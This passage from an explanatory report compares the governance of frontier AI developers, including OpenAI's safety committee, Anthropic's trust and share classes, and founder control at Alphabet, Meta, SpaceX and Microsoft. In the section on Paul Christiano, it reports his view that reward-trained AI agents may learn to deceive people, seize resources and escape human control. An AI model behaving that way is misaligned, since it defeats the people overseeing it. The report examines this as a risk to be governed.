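| Stopping a release | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. |
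| Information | The SSC's chair stays off the company's board but can attend all its meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly receive. |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff, models and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the Foundation's board decides. |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one director besides the SSC's chair serves only on the Foundation's board. |
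| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. |
| Changes | The Foundation tells California's attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, and gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its right to appoint directors. |

Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court hears disputes about it. In November 2026, California sued over the Hugging Face break-in under other state laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the Foundation as defendants.

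Ebrahim (2026), a scholar at Tufts University, points out that the mission-only rule goes well beyond the usual duty to balance interests, which lets the board decide how much weight to give each interest. When OpenAI's directors make safety decisions, they must not consider shareholders' interests at all. If another month of tests would cost $2 billion in lost sales, a director may not count that loss as a reason to skip the tests.

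But the rule does not require directors to put safety first. The mission allows them to vote either way on a risky model, so a director who sincerely believes that humanity would gain more from its early release than it would lose could vote to launch it.

The wording of the mission therefore matters. Fortune reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, and Ebrahim told the magazine that the company's changes signalled it was prioritising profits over safety. The legal position looks less alarming, because the memorandum leaves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and the Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including safe development and distribution.

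The rule's scope is also unclear. The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except to say that they include everything the SSC decides. The rule surely covers when to launch a model with new hacking abilities, but not what to charge for a subscription. If OpenAI decided to build agents that work unsupervised for days because customers would pay for them, the rule might or might not apply. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict. It argues that under the previous structure, the mission took priority over profit in every kind of decision.

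The coalition says the nonprofit has also lost some of its control over AGI. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen never to sell it. Those rights no longer exclude AGI. The Foundation can still stop an AGI system on safety grounds, but it has no separate right to decide what OpenAI does with one.

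### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations, which the full board could accept or reject. Its first members were Bret Taylor, the board's chair; Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, both directors; and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on whether his own company's safety practices were good enough. Paul Nakasone joined the committee in June.

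The committee reviewed those practices for 90 days and recommended, among other things, that it become independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, named the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman and Taylor were no longer listed. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, although OpenAI said the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board". By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was saying that the committee could delay releases, without that qualification.

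At that time the nonprofit's board governed the whole organisation. When the restructuring created a separate board for the company, the attorneys general had OpenAI keep the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with the nonprofit and state explicitly that the committee could halt a release even when the company's own thresholds allowed it. Without that clause, management could have answered the SSC's objections by saying that the model had met those thresholds.

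### What happens when a model reaches the committee

The company's leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on the safety tests for major releases. The committee also gets regular reports on current and future models and on problems that appear after launch, and it meets OpenAI's safety and security staff. Its members need not rely on management alone, because the memorandum gives the Foundation access to the company's models and employees, so it could run its own tests.

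In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised to brief the committee on "major model releases" but did not define the term. The committee reviewed the release criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI was launching that month. Its remit also covers model development, so it can act before a model is ready for sale.

The memorandum's phrase "approval right" suggests that every important release needs the SSC's consent. If so, a release waits until the SSC approves it, whereas if the SSC can only halt releases, they go ahead unless it objects. A part-time committee might need three weeks to understand a report, and if it only had the power to halt, the model could be released before the committee had finished.

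OpenAI's published documents do not settle which of them applies. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the chief executive, but it predates the restructuring. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, says the SSC has the final word on new models. The contract that creates the approval right would answer the question, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. Nor had it released the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

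The SSC can demand any safeguard, from limiting a launch to vetted customers or requiring another round of outside tests up to halting the release. The memorandum mentions halting a release but not recalling a model already in use, though "mitigation measures" is broad enough that the committee could probably demand that too.

In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to give away money, and had no chief executive of its own. During Musk's lawsuit Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark is weaker evidence than the coalition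 suggests. Still, a few directors with other jobs cannot independently check much of what a company with thousands of employees does. The Foundation's board can hardly blame the company for a shortage of staff, since the memorandum lets the board make the final decision about what it reasonably needs.

The memorandum does not require the SSC to publish its decisions, votes or reasons. The public learned from Kolter's sworn testimony in the Musk case that the committee had twice formally asked for delays. OpenAI's yearly report must show progress toward the mission, but the memorandum leaves the report's contents to the company. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how the SSC used its powers and what the company told it about safety incidents. OpenAI had not published its first yearly report by September 2026.

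### Nine directors on both boards

A nonprofit board can check the company it controls only if its members are willing to overrule it. The Foundation's board had eight members at the restructuring, and all except Kolter also joined the company's board. In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board that September. This brought the Foundation's board to 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

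OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance" and so that the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who sit on the company's board do hear more about its plans, and a nonprofit board that met separately might learn about a dangerous model late. But directors can get this information without a vote, as Kolter does by attending the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

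Critics doubt that the same nine people will restrain themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as people who "largely defer to Altman". Not For Private Gain argues that if most of them put the company first, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss company directors means almost nothing. Under the memorandum, the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train the directors each year on their separate duties.

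Weissman overstates the case. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although it could not keep him out, and Kolter's testimony about delays came after Weissman spoke. The mission-only rule also makes the overlap less harmful for releases than for other business, because a director considering a dangerous model has the same legal duty on both boards, while the duties can conflict on advertising or a merger.

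A legal duty does not change what a person knows or whom they have worked with, so a director who has approved the company's sales targets may still find it hard to delay a product. Three of the SSC's five members are also company directors, if the members OpenAI named in 2024 all still serve. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) noted that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, a news organisation, asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

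A change to the company's bylaws has also made the chief executive harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that dismissal has required the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors since October 2025, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The analysis is by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. If the nine shared directors are the whole company board, it has eight non-employee directors, so a dismissal needs six votes and three of them can block it.

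Kolter and Christiano, the two people with the most freedom to challenge Altman, can vote to halt a model but cannot vote directly to dismiss him, because they are not company directors. The Foundation could replace company directors until six agreed to dismiss him, but most of the people voting on the replacements would be company directors themselves.

### What the directors own and run

Six of the 11 directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The details below come from Not For Private Gain and the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that grades OpenAI on its promises and summarises filings from Musk's lawsuit.

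| Director | Tie | Named as an SSC member since September 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including some $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy; shares in the chipmaker Cerebras | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer; shares in Cerebras | Yes |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | No |
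| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Runs Global Infrastructure Partners, a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund | No |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | No |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer | No |

About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in it. OpenAI was also negotiating to buy power from Helion. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "a pattern of self-dealing". The stakes are conflicts of interest whatever the price was, but they don't by themselves show self-dealing, since a director can have a stake in a supplier that offers a fair price. A committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the stock market regulator to look at Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

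The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides which relationships could compromise a director's judgement. OpenAI counted Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent when it described its new structure. Eight of the nine company directors qualify if independence only means not being an employee. If it also excludes everyone in the table, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman qualify, which is two short of a majority.

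Most of these conflicts concern who gets OpenAI's contracts, so they matter less for release decisions than one might expect from the numbers. They could still lead a director to favour an early launch, since Quora can offer its users a better product when OpenAI releases a better model, and chipmakers and data-centre investors gain when OpenAI grows. D'Angelo is the only SSC member in the table, so the committee is considerably more independent of OpenAI's business than the two full boards.

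### Paul Christiano joins the board

Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 gave the Foundation the second separate director it had promised, seven weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later joined the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he remains a senior technical adviser.

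He votes on the Foundation's board and sits on the SSC, but on the company's board he is, like Kolter, a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation announced that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies only to his government job, so he can still judge OpenAI's models on the SSC. It deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but it also keeps an expert evaluator away from the government's own evaluations.

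Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and called these numbers subjective. He reasons that AI could begin doing AI research by itself in anywhere from several months to several years. These systems would then build better ones, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. Developers also train AI agents to collect as much reward as possible, which may teach the agents to deceive people and seize resources when that increases their reward. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

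He does not believe the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members, the board and OpenAI's leaders take the problem.

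The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the timing of Christiano's appointment as closer to public relations than to good governance, since OpenAI was under attack over the Hugging Face incident. It accepts that he meets the memorandum's minimum, but objects that nine of the 11 directors still have divided duties. The Foundation replies that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Both may be right. A company that only wanted good publicity could have found someone less likely to say that it is not on track, and Christiano's knowledge fills a gap on a committee that had one AI researcher among four members. But he probably has one vote in five, so he still needs to persuade colleagues before he can stop a release.

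Christiano asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could make that easier by publishing the contract that defines his committee's right of approval.

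## Anthropic: an independent trust and seven founders

Anthropic also has an outside body meant to protect its mission, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) works mainly by choosing directors. The trustees, who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, have the right to elect a majority of its board. Since Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled almost everything else shareholders vote on.

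Anthropic (2026) announced a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale. The public buyers cannot outvote the founders, and the seven companies' new shares carry no ordinary vote.

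### Five classes of shares

The company explained the arrangement to investors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. There are five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
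| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| T (one share) | LTBT | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not fill and decides the other matters put to shareholders. The founders' 50.1 per cent stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent of the company's stock and Google's at 13.4 per cent, but neither has a say in who sits on the board because both hold Class N shares.

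### Electing one director and removing another

Suppose investors want a labour economist in one of the three seats filled by the general vote, and the founders want somebody else. Out of every 1,000 votes, the Class F share carries 501 and all the Class A shares carry 499. The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6 per cent of the total, as Financial Express reported from the prospectus. That adds about 112 votes to the founders' side and leaves 387 for everyone else. The economist would lose by 613 to 387 even if every outside shareholder voted for the economist.

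Now suppose the founders and investors both want to remove Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust put on the board. Together they hold all 1,000 votes, but they can't use them to remove him, because the power to remove the trust's directors generally belongs to the Class T share. They would have to persuade the trustees. If the trustees decide by majority, as they do when appointing a new trustee, three of the current four would need to agree.

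The trust has no such power over the other three seats. It cannot remove Dario Amodei from the board, and, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it cannot dismiss him as chief executive either. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, and four of them voting together could outvote the other three.

### Four founders are enough

Founder LLC has seven members: the siblings Daniela and Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, so any four members control it. In the example above, even if three founders sided with the investors and voted their own Class A shares for the economist, the economist would still lose by 565 to 435.

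If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as those of the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Ordinary investors can decide a question only in this case. For example, if one founder has left, the other six are split three against three, and Class A shareholders favour a proposal by 60 to 40, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

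The number of people in control could also shrink. The Class F share lasts until Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them would form a majority and could direct 50.1 per cent of the vote at Anthropic.

A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Straits Times report on a draft of the prospectus. A founder who resigned because they thought a model was too dangerous to release could therefore lose their vote when they most wanted to use it. The rule on quitting prevents somebody who left years ago from controlling the company, but it also means that the founders who keep voting are largely those who are content to stay.

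The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. Each has roughly 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each of the Amodeis has 3.2 per cent of Class A after the sale, and the other five have similar stakes, so the seven together own about 22 per cent of Class A. Their share of the whole company is smaller because Class N shares also have a claim on profits. If Amazon's and Google's combined 28 per cent is all Class N, Class A is at most 72 per cent of the stock, and the founders own at most about 16 per cent of Anthropic.

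The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which may well make them less greedy but does not reduce their power. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own less than half a per cent of Class A and still cast a majority of the votes.

### The trustees

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has covered four of the seven board seats. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim, in this case Anthropic's mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Such a trust normally has no beneficiaries who could take a careless trustee to court, as the children named in a family trust could.

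The trust has room for five trustees and currently has four. They serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Two of the four, the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, joined only in June and October 2026.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Richard Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke covers public policy and Neil Buddy Shah covers social enterprise. None of the four trustees became known for work on AI safety, though Stubbs sits on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance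 rather than for AI safety.

That seems right, and it matters more than it would for an ordinary group of overseers. The trustees need to judge whether the directors they appoint are asking the right questions about a model, even if they don't need to run tests themselves. The trust has not put a specialist in AI safety on the board either. OpenAI now has such specialists in Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, despite the problems with its two overlapping boards.

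### A majority that lasted about a month

Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis had become the trust's fourth appointee on the seven-member board. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, loops reported. The trust had not replaced him when Anthropic filed its prospectus more than five months later, which left three directors from the trust and three others.

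The trust's power to elect a majority of the board therefore does not mean that it has elected one. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing and the seat is still empty, he would decide whether to delay a model if the board split three to three. He would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would not be enough to dismiss him.

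Even when the board is full, the trust might not be able to choose a majority freely. According to Zinner, one of the four seats the trust fills requires additional approval. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats.

The trustees could fix the first problem themselves by appointing a fourth director. Five months is a long time to leave the deciding seat empty at a company that releases several models a year, even though it takes time to find someone who understands AI and has no stake in a competitor.

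### What the trust can do about a dangerous model

Commentators disagree about how much power the trust has over the business. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. In its account, the trustees influence the company mostly by choosing directors and giving advice.

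The two descriptions are compatible if the trust blocks actions indirectly. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else or the sale of most of the company's shares. loops supposes that this notice was meant to let the trust's directors block the action before it happened.

*The Filing*, a post by thesythesis.ai on a website for programmers, claims that Anthropic's safety framework also lets the trust request an external review of the company's risk reports. The post is weak evidence for such an important power. If the claim is correct, a review would not stop a launch, but it would give trustees who are not AI researchers a second opinion on whether a model is dangerous.

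If the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic would release a model on Friday, and they thought the safeguards were too weak, they could try to persuade the directors they appointed. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who would need to read the evidence, attend a board meeting and outvote the remaining directors. This could in principle happen by Friday, but the trust is much better suited to deciding what sort of people supervise Anthropic over several years than to stopping a particular model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the more useful power in an emergency, if its members are prepared to use it.

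### Overruling the trustees

For years, the main worry about the trust was that investors could get rid of it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's. According to the magazine, the key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

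loops looked for this rule in Anthropic's charter and did not find it. The charter allowed the conversion of the Class T stock into ordinary shares only if the trust consented, along with a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that the way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Nor had it published a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint. Anthropic was asking people to regard the trust as a safeguard while keeping back the documents that would tell them how strong it was.

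Since the listing, the more likely threat to the trust comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, outside investors who want faster profits could not abolish the trust on their own, which is an improvement on the earlier arrangement.

But the trust is supposed to restrain the founders, and they can remove this check with their employees' help, so it is least secure when it is needed. Employees might refuse to help, and many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. They also tend to own stock, work for the founders and like their colleagues, so it would be unwise to count on them to back four part-time trustees, whom most of them have never met, in a dispute with Dario Amodei.

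The trust would have a better chance of surviving such a dispute if the founders were divided. They have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, which helps them run the company but makes them less likely to check each other.

### The safety committee and the Nasdaq exemption

KSL reported that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are company directors, so each was chosen either by the trust or in the general vote that the founders control. The full board normally decides what powers such a committee has and can take them back. OpenAI's equivalent belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it rights against the company.

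Nasdaq usually requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to let them handle nominations and executives' pay. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic counts as one because its trust has the right to elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The exemption exists for companies with a dominant owner, but Anthropic qualifies through an independent trust.

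One result is that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, can sit on the nominating committee, which the trustees must notify before they appoint a new trustee. An executive thus learns in advance who may soon help choose the directors who supervise her. The committee has no veto, and a company can have good reasons to check a future trustee for conflicts of interest. Still, a quiet objection from the president could easily deter four trustees who have to work with her.

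### Protection from investors

Anthropic defends this structure by arguing that investors might otherwise punish it for being careful. Its draft prospectus warned them that its decisions might conflict even with their long-term financial interests. Its examples of restraint were the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and its choice not to build image and video generators. A hedge fund that disliked such choices at an ordinary listed company could buy shares and campaign to replace the directors, but at Anthropic the campaign would be a waste of money.

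Critics reply that the founders have used a worthy mission to take control that their shares would not give them. Protos calls even seven people a concerningly small number. With one vote per share and no Class F, the founders would have about 22 per cent of the general vote, instead of about 61 per cent. Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg shows that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Unlike most of those companies, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same document that describes its voting arrangement.

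"Power grab" fairly describes what happened to the investors' votes, but the investors agreed to it when they bought the shares, and the founders did not take the trust's four seats. The charge is even weaker as a complaint on behalf of the public. If Anthropic had issued only ordinary voting shares, pension funds and asset managers would probably have chosen the other three directors, and a nurse in Kenya would have had no more influence than she has now.

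The stronger objection is that shareholders do not always want less safety than founders. The Straits Times reports that Meta's investors tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and that the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Anthropic's founders could likewise ignore shareholders who demanded more testing. The value of protecting the founders from shareholder pressure therefore depends on the founders remaining cautious for as long as the Class F share lasts.

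Anthropic's governance structure also doesn't remove its need for money. According to Zinner, the company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. It kept about $117 billion from the share sales, which would cover the first year. After that it needs a great deal of revenue, which it must earn by releasing models that customers will pay for. Several of the new shareholders without votes are also suppliers, and their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses the rent. Zinner found no evidence that they had used those contracts to put pressure on Anthropic, but they would have leverage over the company if it fell behind on rent, even without votes.

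The founders also compete by choice. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Pausing alone might achieve little, but investors did not force that judgement on the founders, and shareholders cannot change it by vote.

### Whom the founders and trustees answer to

Eleven people hold the special voting powers, seven through Founder LLC and four through the trust. The founders gave themselves their role, and the trustees appoint one another. No government, electorate or users' organisation chooses any of them or can remove them. Anthropic has consulted members of the public on how its models should behave, but the people consulted did not get a vote on its directors.

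The listing did make the company somewhat more accountable. Anthropic had to disclose who controls it, and it can be sued if the disclosure document is misleading. More shareholders can also sue over its public mission. They now need $2 million of stock, about 24,100 shares at the offer price, which a group of small investors could pool. However, the law's standard for directors is still lenient.

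The public may also get money from Anthropic, which has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, enough to make the fund one of the largest charitable endowments in the world. But Class N shares carry no general vote, so the fund cannot use them to influence the company.

The trust's empty fifth seat would be an easy place to start giving the public a voice. The trustees could ask an outside body, such as a panel of citizens chosen by lot, to propose candidates, and then appoint one by majority vote. One trustee in five could not control the trust, but would have the same information as the others and could ask why the board still lacked a director.

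## Google, Meta, SpaceX and Microsoft: ordinary boards and controlling founders

The founders of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and SpaceX have far more votes than their shares of the business would normally give them, but no trust or nonprofit appoints any of the directors. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and no outside body appoints its directors. None of the four is a public benefit corporation (PBC).

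### What the founders can decide alone

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4 and 25.3 per cent of Alphabet's votes on 6 April 2026, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none. Their combined 52.7 per cent lets them elect every director, remove any director with or without cause, and defeat any shareholder proposal.

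Neither Page nor Brin can win a shareholder vote alone. If they disagreed and everyone voted, Page would need about 48 per cent of the other shareholders' votes to win and Brin about 52 per cent, so the other shareholders would decide. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has less than 1 per cent of the votes, and the founders together could replace directors until the board agreed to dismiss him.

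Mark Zuckerberg alone has 60.8 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to Meta (2026), though he owns only about 13 per cent of the shares. He is both chairman and chief executive. The board can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could vote out the directors who did it by the next annual meeting at the latest, and their successors could reappoint him.

Eleven of Meta's twelve directors count as independent, although Meta, like Anthropic, is exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. Those rules define independence mainly by jobs and business ties, so a director with no such ties to Meta can count as independent even if they owe their seat to Zuckerberg.

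Elon Musk has the most secure position of all. SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. SpaceX told investors that Musk would hold about 82.3 per cent of the votes after the share sale if the banks took up their option on extra shares, which they did. He elects a majority of the board because he holds most of the Class B shares, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and for now his overall majority of the votes lets him elect the rest too. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected that Class B shareholders would keep the right to elect 51 per cent of the directors as long as a single Class B share existed.

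At SpaceX, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, Fortune (2026) reported, so the board cannot dismiss him. At most companies with supervoting shares, the board can at least formally dismiss the chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. If Meta's directors thought Zuckerberg was about to release a dangerous model, they could dismiss him and hold the model back until he replaced them, and even a few days' delay might matter.

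xAI once had a public purpose in its legal form. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, and it gave up the status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025. Musk had meanwhile sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The change took little from the public, because Musk controlled xAI either way. But xAI's directors lost the legal protection that the benefit form gives to a cautious board, and for more than a year hardly anyone outside the company noticed.

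### Microsoft's board

Microsoft's shares carry one vote each, and its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the votes. Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive, owns well under 1 per cent of the shares, too few to vote out the directors on his own if they dismissed him.

Such a board mostly chooses its own members, because it nominates the candidates and scattered shareholders rarely organise against them. But shareholders can still apply pressure. In 2013 the investment firm ValueAct won the right to a seat on Microsoft's board with less than 1 per cent of the shares, because other investors shared its unhappiness with the company's performance. An investor who thought safety tests were costing Microsoft too much could try the same thing, and so could one who wanted more tests. At Meta, neither could succeed without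 Zuckerberg's support.

Microsoft's directors are therefore more accountable than Meta's, but only to shareholders. This accountability makes the company safer only if shareholders care about safety or expect accidents to cost them money.

### Who reviews a model before release

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's document, staff first run general tests of a model's reasoning, programming and ability to work independently during training, at two later stages and again before release. A model that does well goes through a deeper assessment, which rates its danger as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Experts outside the development team decide whether to bring in external testers.

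If the rating is high or critical, staff must add protections and test again until the rating falls to medium or low. They then send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, arguing that the protections are adequate, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release it securely. Those officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft promises to pause development and release if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough.

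None of this binds Nadella, who leads the Senior Leadership Team. According to an older Microsoft page, that team makes the final decision on the most sensitive releases. The framework also provides for internal audit and board oversight, but it does not require the board to approve a model.

Microsoft used to share some of this power with OpenAI through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board reviewed the most capable models before their first release, under processes dating from 2021. But in 2022 Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without waiting for the board's review. The company confirmed this in 2024, after a former OpenAI researcher had made it public.

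Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework allowed the release of a model with certain dangerous abilities only after review by an internal body, such as DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. Formally, this gives the reviewers a veto over a product team, but they are Google employees, and nothing in the framework lets them overrule Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

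Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left release decisions to unnamed senior decision-makers. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI planned to make individual employees responsible for particular risks but did not set up a committee that could stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers, found that most had no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions.

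The boards have committees that cover AI among many other things. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October 2025, handles AI risks "as needed" and met once that year. Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees compliance for generative AI, along with the accounts, tax planning and privacy. These committees could warn the full board about a model, but unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, none has a contractual right to stop a release.

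### What shareholders asked for in 2026

Shareholders who want more oversight can put a proposal to the annual meeting. The pension plan of the United Church of Canada and its allies asked Alphabet to give the board's audit committee formal responsibility for AI and its risks to human rights. They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025. The board replied that all the directors already discussed AI regularly and that their technical knowledge made a special mandate unnecessary.

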